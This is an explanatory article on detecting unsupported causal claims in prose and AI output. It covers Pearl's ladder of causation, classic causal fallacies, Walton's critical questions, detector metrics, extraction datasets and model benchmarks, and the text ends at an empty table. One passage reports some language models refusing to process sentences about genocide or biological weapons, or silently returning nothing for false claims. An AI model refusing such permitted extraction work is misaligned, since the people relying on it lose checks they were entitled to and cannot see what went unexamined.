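# Detecting Unsupported Causal Claims in Human and Machine Reasoning

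## Causal claims and what it takes to support them

A causal claim is a statement that changing one thing changes, or changed, another. Examples are "smoking causes lung cancer" and "he fell because the ladder slipped". People make such claims constantly, usually without giving evidence, and usually no one objects. A causal claim is unsupported if the evidence and assumptions offered for it do not warrant it, whether or not it is true. Since antiquity, logicians have collected the typical ways people make unsupported causal claims. Statisticians and epidemiologists have developed methods for avoiding them. More recently, computer scientists have tried to build programs that find them in ordinary prose and in the output of language models, which can produce fluent causal explanations of almost anything.

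Any such program, and any human reader doing the same job, first has to settle how much evidence is enough, and of what kind.

### An argument about tablets

Consider an invented argument of a familiar sort:

> Schools that gave every pupil a tablet had a pass rate 18 points higher than other schools. Tablets make pupils more engaged. Engaged pupils learn more. So tablets for all schools will raise pass rates.

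The difference is in percentage points, so 79% in the tablet schools and 61% elsewhere would fit. If we assume the figure is correct, the remaining claims are an explanation about engagement and a prediction about a policy.

Most people argue for causes in much this way, by citing a mechanism, a process through which the cause produces its effect. Oestermeier and Hesse found that 78.2% of the causal arguments in a collection of natural texts did so, while the next most common type made up 3.9%, according to *Causal argument* (Hahn, Bluhm and Zenker, 2017). In the tablet argument, the mechanism is engagement. Citing it makes the forecast more believable, but mechanisms are also easy to invent. A critic could give just as much evidence by replying that tablets distract pupils and distracted pupils learn less.

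### The ladder of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts claims into three levels, which people in the field call the ladder of causation.

An association claim is about which things occur together, for example that pupils at schools that gave out tablets are more likely to pass than pupils elsewhere. It concerns $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of outcome *y* among the cases where one observes *x*. An intervention claim is about what would happen if someone changed something, for example that more pupils would pass if the ministry gave every pupil a tablet. Pearl writes this as $P(y \mid do(x))$, where *do(x)* means setting a variable from outside rather than observing its value. A counterfactual claim is about how a past case would have turned out under different conditions, for example that Amina, who had no tablet and failed, would have passed if her school had given her one.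 Its notation is $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that the outcome would have been *y* under *x*, given that it was in fact *y'* under *x'*. Only intervention and counterfactual claims, the upper two rungs of Pearl's ladder, are causal claims.

Information from one rung cannot by itself answer a question on a higher one. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) illustrates this with a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price tomorrow. Records of what customers bought at past prices cannot answer this, however many the shop has, because earlier price rises happened in particular circumstances and customers may react differently to this one. Experiments alone cannot answer counterfactual questions either. A controlled trial can show what a drug does across a group of patients, but nobody can re-run it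 on the people who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it.

An analyst can sometimes compute the effect of an intervention from purely observational data by adding assumptions about what causes what. The conclusion then depends partly on those assumptions, which is why the definition of an unsupported claim mentions them alongside the evidence. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) states that each step up the ladder requires strictly stronger assumptions or data.

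The tablet argument starts from an association, the 18-point gap, and ends with an intervention, tablets for all schools. Only the two sentences about engagement connect them, and those are themselves causal claims made without evidence. Chang and Chang (2026) call this move from a lower rung to a higher one "rung collapse" and list it among the typical failures of causal reasoning. Their paper, *TRACE*, proposes a format in which AI systems would record their reasoning for later audit.

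### Unsupported, false, mistaken, invalid

*Fallacies* (Hansen, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "fallacy". Everyday speakers mostly use the word for a false belief that many people hold, while scholars mostly use it for a bad argument that looks like a good one. Unsupported causal claims are fallacies in the scholarly sense, and their conclusions can still be true.

Someone who says "smoking causes lung cancer, because my uncle smoked and died of it" has made a true claim but argued for it badly. Non-smokers get lung cancer too, so we can't tell from the uncle's death alone whether smoking caused his cancer.

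A causal claim can also be well supported and still be false. Suppose a ministry draws lots among 400 schools, gives tablets to half of them, and two years later finds a pass rate five points higher in the tablet schools. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one in a hundred such trials. The ministry concludes that tablets raise pass rates. Ten later trials find no effect, and it becomes clear that the first result was due to chance. The ministry's claim was false, but it had good support at the time. Walton and Gordon (2009), in *Jumping to a Conclusion*, use a similar, non-causal case. If a competent security service searches a man's record thoroughly and finds no trace of spying, it is reasonable to conclude that he is not a spy. That conclusion can still be wrong, as the case of Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviets, shows.

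So a claim judged "unsupported" may still be true. Tablets may well raise pass rates, but the tablet argument needs either better evidence or a weaker conclusion. A checker who finds that the conclusion is true has not checked whether the argument supports it.

The amount of support a causal claim needs also depends on what is at stake. Walton and Gordon borrow the idea of a proof standard from law, where a civil claimant must prove a case on the preponderance of evidence and a criminal prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The 18-point gap might be enough for one head teacher to try tablets with one class, but it does not justify a national purchase.

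A factual error is a separate problem. If the gap was really 8 points, someone misread a spreadsheet, and looking up the figure settles it. Correcting the figure doesn't support the claim that the policy caused the gap.

It is also easy to mistake the tablet argument for simply an invalid deduction. A deduction is invalid when its premises could be true and its conclusion false, as in "Every tablet school has fast internet, and this school has fast internet, so this is a tablet school." Almost every causal argument from evidence is invalid by that definition. The textbook chapter *Causal reasoning* observes that an investigator can list all the evidence about a plane crash and still not be certain of its cause, yet have a very good argument. Another textbook chapter, *Inductive Logic I*, therefore calls such arguments strong or weak instead of valid or invalid, depending on how probable the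 premises make the conclusion.

A valid argument can also fail to support a causal claim. Anyone can make the tablet argument valid by adding the premise "If tablet schools do better, then tablets raise pass rates," but that premise itself needs support. Walton and Gordon find the same problem in the accusations of the US senator Joseph McCarthy. When nothing in the files disproved a person's Communist connections, McCarthy treated that as a sign that the person had them. The inference is valid when set out formally, but its major premise reverses the burden of proof.

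### The classic errors

Taking correlation for causation is the most general of the named errors. The arguer concludes that one thing produces another because the two vary together. *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (2020) reports an experiment on how people read the output of question-answering software. Of 200 participants, 46% agreed that a scatterplot implied a causal relationship and gave the correlation as their reason, while only 8.5% objected that correlation is not causation. An explicit warning beside the chart lowered people's agreement.

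*Post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this", infers cause from order in time, as in concluding that the cock's crow makes the sun rise because the crow comes first. Hahn, Bluhm and Zenker mention the debunked claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which could seem plausible because of the timing of vaccination and of the first overt signs of autism. The tablet version would be "pass rates went up the year after the tablets arrived, so the tablets raised them". Many authors use "post hoc" loosely for any inference from correlation to cause.

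Reverse causation means mistaking an effect for its cause. *The argument from correlation to cause in science communication* (Demollin, 2021) traces an example from a journal to the news. Montag and colleagues tracked the phones of 62 people and found that those who opened Facebook more often had less grey matter in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system. They wrote that they could not tell whether the smaller volume led to heavier use or resulted from it. But a news site reported that Facebook addiction causes a decrease in grey matter.

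In the single-cause error, the cause an arguer names may be real, but the arguer treats it as the only one. Walton and Gordon analyze a textbook example: there are more laws than ever and more crimes than ever, so to reduce crime we must eliminate the laws. Anyone who argues this way infers causation from correlation. They also assume, without saying so, that removing one cause of something removes the thing, which is false whenever the thing has other causes. Someone could make the same mistake by crediting only the tablets when a school bought tablets and hired three mathematics teachers in the same year.

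The names of causal fallacies are useful reminders, but they do not settle hard cases. According to the chapter on causal reasoning in *Fallacies and Argument Appraisal*, there is no clear agreement on how to analyse causation, so a reader can identify plainly faulty arguments but will still struggle with contentious ones.

### Walton's scheme and its questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton took a more forgiving view of these arguments. An argumentation scheme, in his sense, is a common pattern of reasoning that provisionally supports its conclusion, along with critical questions about where the pattern tends to fail. The scheme from correlation to cause has one premise, that A and B are positively correlated, and concludes that A causes B. Walton and Gordon ask whether there really is a correlation, whether there is reason to think it is more than a coincidence, and whether some third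 factor could be causing both A and B. They call these three questions a simplified set and refer to a fuller list of seven in Walton's earlier work. Others have extended the set. Demollin has eight questions, including whether B might cause A, while Chang and Chang also ask whether there is a plausible mechanism and whether the relation would survive an intervention.

Put to the tablet argument, the questions come out as follows.

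*Is the correlation real, and more than chance?* The argument includes a gap but not the number of schools. One unusually good year group could produce the gap if there were only six tablet schools, but chance would be a poor explanation if there were six hundred. It would also help to know whether the gap appears in more than one year.

*Could a third factor produce both?* School funding could explain both tablet use and higher pass rates. Suppose pupils at well-funded schools pass at a rate of 85% and pupils at poorly funded schools at 55%, with or without tablets. Suppose also that all schools are the same size, and that well-funded schools make up 80% of the tablet schools but only 20% of the others. The pass rate is then 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 55 = 79% in tablet schools and 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 55 = 61% in the others, an 18-point gap even though tablets have no effect. Funding is a confounder,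 a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other.

*Could the causation run the other way?* Sometimes common knowledge answers this. Windmills turn faster in strong wind, and, as Demollin notes, nobody needs a study to rule out that windmills cause the wind. Common knowledge doesn't rule out reverse causation for schools, since a school with excellent results may attract the donations that pay for tablets. Pass rates from before the tablets arrived would help answer the question, but the argument doesn't include any.

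*Is there a plausible mechanism?* Engagement is a plausible mechanism, but it requires two causal claims: that tablets affect engagement and that engagement affects learning. The questions in this list apply to each claim.

*Would the relation hold under an intervention?* The conclusion is about all schools, including those that chose not to buy tablets. Schools that bought them probably had teachers who wanted to use them. The data do not cover what happens when a ministry sends tablets to the other schools.

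The 18-point gap is still useful, since Walton and Gordon stress that a correlation legitimately suggests a causal connection worth investigating. Dismissing correlations altogether is also an error, one the tobacco industry made for years with the evidence on lung cancer. An argument can also hold up when some questions remain unanswered. One of Demollin's eight questions is whether a missing premise blocks the inference in the case at hand, and in the windmill case it does not. The tablet claim is unsupported because its open questions have plausible answers that would explain the gap just as well. Real causal claims tend to require patiently ruling out such alternatives. According to Battersby and Bailin, epidemiologists seldom establish a causal claim with a single critical experiment and have to argue from many relevant considerations.

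A list of questions does not measure how much an argument is weakened when one of them goes unanswered. For that, Hahn, Bluhm and Zenker turn to probability. Two arguments from correlation to cause have the same form, they point out, and yet one can be strong and the other feeble, so the difference has to lie in the content. Bayes' rule makes the dependence on content explicit. Write *C* for the causal claim and *E* for the evidence:

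$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that the evidence would be less likely if the claim were false. If richer schools buy more tablets, a large gap is likely whether or not tablets work. Say the chance is 90% if they work and 80% if they do not. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.125, so someone who starts at even odds on whether tablets work should move from 50% to 53% confidence. If the schools are instead drawn by lot, the chance of a large gap might be 90% if tablets work and 5% if they do not. The ratio is then 18, and confidence should rise from 50% to about 95%. These numbers are made up, and in practice people rarely have good ones. This is one reason why scholars in Walton's tradition prefer to think in terms of burden of proof, where a good critical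 question shifts the burden back to the arguer. Chang and Chang propose using the critical questions as a quick first screen and, wherever a question has a formal counterpart in causal inference, using the formal test to decide.

### Support that nobody states

"He fell because the ladder slipped" is stated without premises. ("Because" introduces a cause here, but in "Jones did it, because Miller saw him" it introduces evidence.) On a strict reading of the definition, the ladder claim is therefore unsupported, and so is nearly every causal remark in ordinary prose. A checker that flagged them all would be useless, so shared background knowledge has to count as some support.

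An evaluator can credit an argument for an unstated premise without excusing every gap by writing the premise down. When a connecting premise is missing, Chang and Chang have the evaluator supply the smallest proposition that would connect the reasons to the conclusion and label it as the evaluator's own addition. If no plausible proposition would connect them, the evaluator rejects the step as a non sequitur, meaning that its conclusion does not follow from the reasons given. They also track how much the evaluator had to add, because additions improve the reconstruction but not the original argument.

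In the ladder example, the bridge is the generalization that people standing on a ladder that slips usually fall. Readers would accept this without knowing anything about the man. But it doesn't show that this ladder slipped, or that it slipped before he fell. He might have fainted and kicked it away as he went down. The writer's word is enough to support that part of the claim in a letter to a friend, but a dispute with an insurer would require evidence such as a witness or a scuff mark on the floor.

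In the tablet example, the bridging premise would have to be something like "tablet schools and other schools were alike in everything else that affects pass rates". Nobody knows whether that is true, and what is known about school budgets is evidence against it.

A workable rule is that background knowledge supports a causal claim when informed readers would accept the bridging premise independently of the conclusion, and when that knowledge rules out the rival explanations that matter under the applicable standard of proof. The rule can fail because widely shared beliefs can be wrong. Medieval Europeans thought lice were good for the health because the sick rarely had any, but in fact lice leave a body with a fever. "Engaged pupils learn more" is similarly familiar and may be true, but a checker who accepts it on familiarity alone would also have accepted the belief about lice. Writing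 the assumption down at least gives someone else the chance to dispute it.

### Scoring a detector

Careful readers will draw that line in different places, so anyone who tests a detector of unsupported claims needs to measure both how well the detector matches human labels and how well humans match each other. The same few measures recur across the field. Suppose human annotators have labelled 100 causal claims, and a program then flags those it takes to be unsupported:

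| | Labelled unsupported | Labelled supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that deserved it: 24 of 40, or 0.60. Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the program caught: 24 of 30, or 0.80. A program can buy either one at the expense of the other, by flagging almost nothing or almost everything, so researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

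$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.80}{1.40} \approx 0.69$$

Sensitivity is the medical name for recall. Specificity is the share of supported claims that the program correctly left unflagged, here 54 of 70, or 0.77. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels, is 0.78, but a program that never flags anything would score 0.70.

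Precision depends heavily on how common unsupported claims are, so a detector that does well on a balanced test set can produce mostly false alarms on real text where such claims are rare. If the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, checks 1,000 claims of which only 50 are unsupported, it catches 40 of them and raises about 217 false alarms. Its precision drops from 0.60 to about 0.16.

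Agreement between annotators needs a correction for luck, since two people who both label most claims "supported" will often agree without thinking. Cohen's kappa makes the correction:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each person assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the program in the table were replaced by a second human annotator, the two people would agree on 24 + 54 = 78 of the 100 claims, so $p_o$ would be 0.78. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, would be 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54. Kappa would then be 0.24 / 0.46, or a middling 0.52. The second annotator's F1 against the first would be 0.69, the same as the program's, so where people agree only this well, a program that scores 0.69 may do the job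 about as well as another person would.

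## Recognising causal claims in text

Before anyone can judge whether a causal claim has support, someone has to identify the claim and record the cause, the effect, whether the effect goes up or down, who makes the claim, and how firmly they make it. In the tablet argument, the claims are explicit, roughly one per sentence. Other prose is denser. Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *ClimateCause*, annotated 75 statements from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and found 874 causal relations. The phrase "anthropogenic greenhouse gas emissions" contains one, because "anthropogenic" means that humans cause the emissions.

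### Markers, verbs, hedges and silence

The easiest causal claims to find contain an explicit marker such as "causes", "leads to", "because" or "due to". A program can search for these words, but it will also pick up sentences that give a reason for a belief or a decision. Human annotators also mislabel such sentences. *PubMedCausal* (Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 30,000 labelled passages from medical abstracts, includes a passage labelled as cause and effect in which researchers found an examination well tolerated and "consequently" supported its introduction. The finding is their reason for a recommendation, so a checker should not test the passage as a claim about the examination's effect on patients.

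Many ordinary verbs include causation in their meaning. To kill is to cause to die, and "raise", "reduce", "break" and "prevent" are causal in the same way. "The frost killed the vines" therefore makes a causal claim without a marker such as "because".

Hedged wording, such as "linked to", "associated with", "a risk factor for" and "increases the risk of", is harder to classify. A writer can weaken any of these phrases further with "may" or "could". The experiment in *Message reactance as a mediator of effects of alcohol and cancer risk messages* used four relation words, each with and without "may", to produce eight versions of the same claim about alcohol and cancer.

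Researchers disagree about which wordings count as causal. *Watch your language*, a survey of wording in veterinary research, classes "risk factor" as non-causal and "increases" as causal. By that rule, "obesity increases lameness" is a causal claim but "obesity is a risk factor for lameness" is not, although the owner of an overweight dog would probably take the same advice from both.

Writers can also suggest causation without stating it: "The tablets arrived in September. By June the pass rate was up ten points." Most people will infer that the tablets helped, and the writer can later deny having claimed it. *Post hoc* reasoning often takes this form.

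People disagree about whether a text makes a causal claim and which words signal it. When two annotators independently decided whether a passage in PubMedCausal contained a causal relation, their kappa was 0.48. Allein and colleagues' two annotators agreed perfectly on which of 11 trial statements contained causation, but their kappa for which words signalled it was −0.075, slightly worse than chance. Often one annotator had missed a relation and accepted it once the other pointed it out. So a single reader's list of the causal claims in a dense text will usually be incomplete.

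### Three headlines as records

Users posted the following three titles to r/science, a Reddit forum for research news. The examples come from *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* (Hagen, Allein and Potthast, 2026).

1. "Altitude adaptation in Tibetans caused by introgression of Denisovan-like DNA"
2. "Study finds peanut consumption in infancy may prevent peanut allergy"
3. "Exercise 'no help for depression'"

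(Introgression is the spread of genes from one population into another through interbreeding, and the Denisovans were an extinct group of humans.) A checker could record them like this:

| | Title 1 | Title 2 | Title 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | "caused by" | "prevent" | "no help for" |
| Cause | introgression of Denisovan-like DNA | eating peanuts in infancy | exercise |
| Effect | altitude adaptation in Tibetans | peanut allergy | depression |
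| Polarity | produces it | lowers it | lowers it |
| Asserted or denied | asserted | asserted | denied |
| Strength | plain | hedged ("may") | plain |
| Who claims it | the poster | a study, according to the poster | an unnamed source whom the title quotes |

The direction of causation is easy to get wrong in the Tibetan title because the effect comes first. The record of the peanut title has to keep the words "in infancy". Without them, the claim becomes that eating peanuts prevents peanut allergy, which is close to nonsense and dangerous advice for someone who already has the allergy.

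Polarity and denial need separate rows. "Prevents" is a full causal claim with a downward effect, whereas the exercise title denies that any such effect exists. Hagen, Deckers and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text*, use a notation from the logician Turner to keep the cases apart, where $\mathsf{C}$ stands for "it is caused that":

$$A \rightarrow \mathsf{C}B \qquad\quad A \rightarrow \mathsf{C}\neg B \qquad\quad A \rightarrow \neg\mathsf{C}B$$

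A writer can claim that A brings about B, that A prevents B, or that A does not bring about B. Claiming prevention requires evidence that A makes a difference to B, whereas the denial requires evidence that it makes none.

None of the rows covers whether the claim is true or well supported. That judgement comes later, and is much easier to make about a record than about a headline.

### What readers take the wording to mean

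An experiment from late 2025 suggests that readers do not neatly rank causal phrases by strength, with "causes" at the top, "increases the risk" below it and "linked to" at the bottom. The strength row therefore probably can't be filled in from a dictionary.

In September 2025 the Trump administration warned that taking Tylenol (acetaminophen, or paracetamol) during pregnancy could cause autism in the child. KFF, a health policy organisation, then polled Americans about the claim. *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, a summary by the pollster SSRS, reports that 4% thought it definitely true that Tylenol "increases the risk" of autism and 35% thought it definitely false. But the headline of KFF's announcement, *Poll: After President Trump's Warning*, was about whether Tylenol "causes autism", and many news reports made the same change in wording.

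To find out whether the switch matters, Julie Downs of Carnegie Mellon University, Caitlin Drummond Otten of Arizona State University and Stephanie Anglin recruited 2,000 people online and randomly gave each of them one of three wordings: "increases risk", "causes" or "a mere link". According to Arizona State's account, Busch (2026), in *Correlation or causation?*, the researchers expected agreement to be highest for "a mere link" and lowest for "causes". The supplement to Downs, Drummond Otten and Anglin (2026), *Endorsement of Increased-Risk Claims About Tylenol and Autism May Not Reflect Causal Beliefs*, gives these shares of people who thought the statement probably or definitely true, among the 1,957 who passed an attention check:

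| | "A mere link" | "Increases risk" | "Causes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college degree | 24.9% | 23.9% | 24.4% |
| College degree | 19.4% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| Everyone | 22.0% | 22.4% | 18.0% |

People without a degree agreed equally often whichever of the three phrases they saw. Graduates were clearly less likely to agree when the phrase was "causes", but agreed about equally often with the other two.

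Busch summarises this as agreement "at similar rates", which is slightly too strong. The sample was only large enough to reliably detect gaps of at least six or seven points, so the overall 4.4-point difference between "causes" and "increases risk" might be real, and an analysis using the full four-point answer scale suggests it is (p = 0.015). The experiment also didn't measure how people interpreted the statements they agreed with. Two people can both agree that there is "a mere link" when one means a correlation and the other means that the drug does harm. Answers differed far more by party than by wording, with 46.7% of Republicans and 6.9% of Democrats endorsing the "increases risk" version.

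In other experiments too, hedging did not reliably weaken the conclusions people drew. In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, 142 psychologists rated hypothetical non-experimental studies. They rated the design and analysis higher when the description used ambiguous statistical language than when it used plainly causal language, and they thought the ambiguous versions supported policy recommendations at least as well. In *Developing cancer warning statements for alcoholic beverages*, readers found "increases your risk" slightly more believable than "can cause".

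A checker should record the phrase as the author wrote it, without assuming that "linked to" isn't causal. The way the author uses a hedged claim is a better guide to its meaning than the wording. Suppose an article reports that screen time is "linked to" poor sleep, then tells parents to take phones away at night. The advice makes sense only if screens affect sleep, so the article needs to support an intervention claim, namely that taking phones away improves sleep.

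### Denials

Until recently, people who built programs to extract causal claims from text mostly ignored denials of causation or filtered them out. Some labelled them as causal. PolitiCAUSE, a collection of political speech, instructed annotators to mark sentences such as "The policy did not improve the situation" as causal.

Hagen and colleagues took an existing collection of news sentences and rewrote about half of the causal ones by hand so that they denied the relation. Two annotators then relabelled all the sentences, with an agreement of kappa = 0.74 on a balanced sample. The resulting dataset has 892 sentences that assert a cause, 910 that deny one and 1,613 that do neither. The denials take many forms besides "A does not cause B". A writer can also say that B happened despite A, that A was in vain, that B would have been just as likely without A, or that A came only after B.

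The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the original collection and tested it on 105 unseen denials. It classified 50 as causal claims and 55 as non-causal. After training on the new collection, it correctly identified 99 as denials and classified only 3 as causal claims. However, it found slightly fewer ordinary causal claims, 56 of 80 compared with 63 before. Natural denials may also be harder to recognise than these, because rewriting leaves traces, as in a sentence where workers go on strike "despite demanding" higher pay.

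An extractor with no category for denials will be biased towards finding causes. Suppose that 60 articles say sugar makes children hyperactive and 40 deny it. An extractor that catches every assertion and mistakes denials for assertions at RoBERTa's original rate will count 19 of the 40 denials as assertions and discard the other 21, leaving 79 articles in favour and none against.

Hagen, Allein and Potthast point out that two large collections of causal relations from the web, CauseNet and Cause Effect Graph, contain the claims that vaccines cause autism and that sugar causes hyperactivity, but do not mark these claims as disputed.

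The 2025 list of denials includes "There is no evidence that A causes B", which Hagen and colleagues treat as a way of denying that A causes B. A person who says this may mean only that the claim is unsupported, not that it is false, so the statement deserves its own category when the goal is to check whether claims have support. The 2026 paper leaves statements that question the evidence for a causal relation to future work.

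### Claim graphs and causal graphs

Joining the records, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, produces a claim graph. It looks like the causal graphs that statisticians use, but it records who says that one thing causes another.

Suppose a ministry claims that tablets raise pass rates and a teachers' union denies it. A head teacher says that good pass rates attract donations, and a charity reports that donations pay for tablets. A claim graph can record all four statements with their sources, even though two conflict and three form a circle. A causal graph represents one set of assumptions about how schools work. Whoever draws it must decide whether to include the arrow from tablets to pass rates, and must break the circle, for instance by separating this year's pass rate from next year's.

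| | Claim graph | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| An arrow from A to B means | a named source claims, or denies, that A causes B | in this model, A directly affects B |
| Contradictions | stay side by side | someone must resolve them first |
| Circles | allowed | not allowed in a directed acyclic graph |
| Main use | finding and comparing what people claim | working out what an intervention would do, given data or equations |

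Treating a causal claim as supported because many people repeat it is itself an unsupported causal inference. Anyone who checks reasoning against a graph built from text has to deal with this problem.

Hagen, Allein and Potthast built a graph of causal claims from 807,335 r/science titles. Their program identifies titles that contain causal information, marks possible causes and effects, and classifies each pair as asserted, denied or neither. It then tidies the phrases and orders them from general to specific. The program extracted 198,641 relations, of which 8,564 (4.3%) are denials. In 143 cases, the graph contains both an assertion and a denial of the same relation. In another 99, a general claim conflicts with a more specific one, as "fire causes smoke" would conflict with "methane fire does not cause smoke". The specific claim may then be an exception to a rule that usually holds.

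Some causal claims only appear to contradict each other. The graph that contains the exercise title above also contains an opposite one, "Exercise Can Prevent Depression". Both could be right if exercise keeps healthy people from becoming depressed but does little for people who are already depressed.

On test collections, the program detected causal text with an F1 of 85% to 87% and marked the right phrases with an F1 of 70% to 73%. Given the correct phrases, it classified the relation between them with an F1 of 89% to 97%. It can still confuse evidence with causes. For example, from "Ultraslow earthquake indicates deep crustal movement" it extracted the claim that the earthquake causes the movement. It also does not yet represent hedging, so "may cause" and "causes" produce the same arrow.

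### How much models recover

Programs find causal claims much more often when the wording marks them explicitly. The best classifier on PubMedCausal was PubMedBERT, a small model pretrained on biomedical text, which Kunle-John and colleagues fine-tuned on half of their passages. It found 84.4% of the test passages that contained at least one explicitly marked causal relation, but only 49.6% of those whose causal relations were all implicit. Its overall F1 was 0.74.

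Much larger general-purpose models did worse when simply given instructions. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of them, reached an F1 of 0.41, and 70% of the passages it flagged contained no causal claim. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (2026) reports a similar pattern for open models, which did best on explicit relations within one sentence. The highest average score for extracting the cause and effect was 47%.

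Training on text from the target field helps. *Capturing causal claims* (2025) trained several language models on 529 causal and 529 non-causal sentences from social science papers about cooperation. Even with so few examples, these models found causal sentences in social science significantly better than models trained only on general-purpose collections. Half of the social science sentences were causal, so precision on whole papers would probably be lower. Performance in one field does not always carry over to another. Kunle-John and colleagues' medical classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.75 on a general collection but only 0.21 to 0.34 on financial text.

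The hardest test uses whole documents. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) collected 292 academic papers that each centre on a causal diagram. They removed the diagram, gave a language model the text and the number of variables, and asked it to reconstruct the diagram. The average paper has about 40,000 characters, and its diagram has 25 variables and 37 arrows. Another language model judged the answers.

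| Model | Precision of arrows | Recall of arrows | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.535 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.510 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.501 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.295 |

The top three, since replaced by stronger models, were leading models at the end of 2025. Their errors were mostly omissions, and they reversed an arrow in fewer than 1.1% of the matched cases. Scores were about half as high on the papers that mention the fewest of their diagram's variables as on those that mention the most. Supplying the names of all the variables barely helped, so Saklad and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is causal reasoning.

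In the benchmark's error analysis, between 85% and 90% of the arrows that models drew had some support in the text, but only 17% to 33% matched an arrow in the authors' diagram. About 12% of the variables in the diagrams never appear in the text. The benchmark therefore partly measures whether a model can guess which relations the authors thought worth drawing, and someone who only wants a list of the causal claims in a document can expect better results than an F1 of 0.535 suggests.

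Models also sometimes omit causes that a text names. One paper lists sunshine, rainfall and arable land as basic conditions for farming, and its diagram has arrows from all three to grain output. DeepSeek R1 mentioned rainfall in its reasoning but left both rainfall and sunshine out of its graph, and it connected arable land to cash crops instead of to grain output.

Polarity, meaning whether a cause and its effect move in the same direction or in opposite ones, is easier to identify. Allein and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 classified the polarity of cause-effect pairs from the climate report with an average F1 of 0.87, rising to 0.95 when it was also given a few examples and the original statement.

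### Recording a false claim faithfully

An extractor has to record false claims, because a checker most needs to see those. A language model's knowledge of the world can interfere with this. In *Causally fooled in the name of being honest?*, García Corral, Béchara and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 7B whether "I couldn't land in Tokyo because Godzilla took over the runway" is a causal sentence. The model's answer was that it is not, because Godzilla does not exist.

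One study tested how well nine models could decide whether a sentence was causal, using 527 sentences from PolitiCAUSE and 50 from political fake news. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.83 on PolitiCAUSE to 0.78 on the fake news, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.74, but Llama 3.1 405B's fell from 0.79 to 0.39. Llama lost only three points on another 50 sentences about events after the models' training data ended, so unfamiliar facts do not explain its large drop on fake news. The results on the two 50-sentence sets are rough because the samples are small, and the models date from 2024.

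The models rarely replaced a false claim with a true one. More often they returned nothing, or extracted the claim correctly and added a warning that it was false or sensitive. Some refused to process sentences that mentioned genocide or biological weapons. A warning does little harm, because a person or a program can remove it. An empty answer is worse, because it looks the same as the answer for a sentence with no causal claim, so the false claim goes unchecked without anyone noticing.

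Rewriting extracted phrases can change their meaning. Hagen, Allein and Potthast tried using a language model to turn such phrases into descriptions that make sense on their own. From the title "Dogs are being trained to sniff your urine for cancer", the model produced a statement that dogs are being trained to sniff out explosives. Human judges found the rewritten versions far less faithful than the untouched phrases, and the researchers used fixed grammatical rules for the final graph instead. They also linked every claim to its source so that readers can compare the record with what the author wrote.

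## Writing an argument out as a causal chain

After listing the causal claims in a text, a checker can arrange them into a causal chain, a sequence of events or variables in which each one is claimed to cause the next. Each cause-effect step is a link. Arguments that cite a mechanism usually leave out some links, and writing out every link often shows that the argument doesn't connect the first event to the last.

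### The tablet argument, link by link

The tablet argument states only the two links that involve engagement. Its conclusion is about a ministry's policy and an exam result, so it also needs a link at each end:

| Link | In the argument? | Evidence for this link |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry sends tablets to all schools → pupils use them in lessons | no | none |
| Pupils use tablets → pupils are engaged | yes | none |
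| Pupils are engaged → pupils learn more | yes | none |
| Pupils learn more → more pupils pass | no | none |

The table omits the 18-point gap because the gap compares tablets with pass rates directly. It doesn't help us decide whether any particular link holds.

The next step is to replace each vague term with something an observer in the classroom could see. When people say that tablets make pupils engaged, they usually mean that pupils are busy with the device, tapping, swiping and rarely looking up. When people say that engaged pupils learn more, they mean pupils who pay attention to the lesson, follow the explanation and try the exercise. Both claims are plausible, but they don't join into a causal chain, because a pupil can be busy with a device without paying attention to the lesson, for example while absorbed in a game.

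To join the two, the argument needs another link from being busy with the device to becoming more attentive to the lesson. The critic who replies that tablets distract pupils is denying this link. The original argument doesn't support it, and a reader could easily miss that it was needed because one word covered both meanings.

The double meaning of "engaged" can inflate a reader's confidence in the argument. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader is 95% confident that tablets keep pupils busy and 90% confident that attentive pupils learn more. Multiplying the two gives about 86%, but this treats "engaged" as busy in the first link and attentive in the second. If it means busy in both, the second link may deserve only 30% confidence, and the product falls to about 29%. If it means attentive in both, the first link may deserve only 40%, and the product is 36%.

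### How chains fail

The tablet chain has a term that changes its meaning, and repairing it exposes a missing link. Chains fail in other ways too:

| Failure | What is wrong | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
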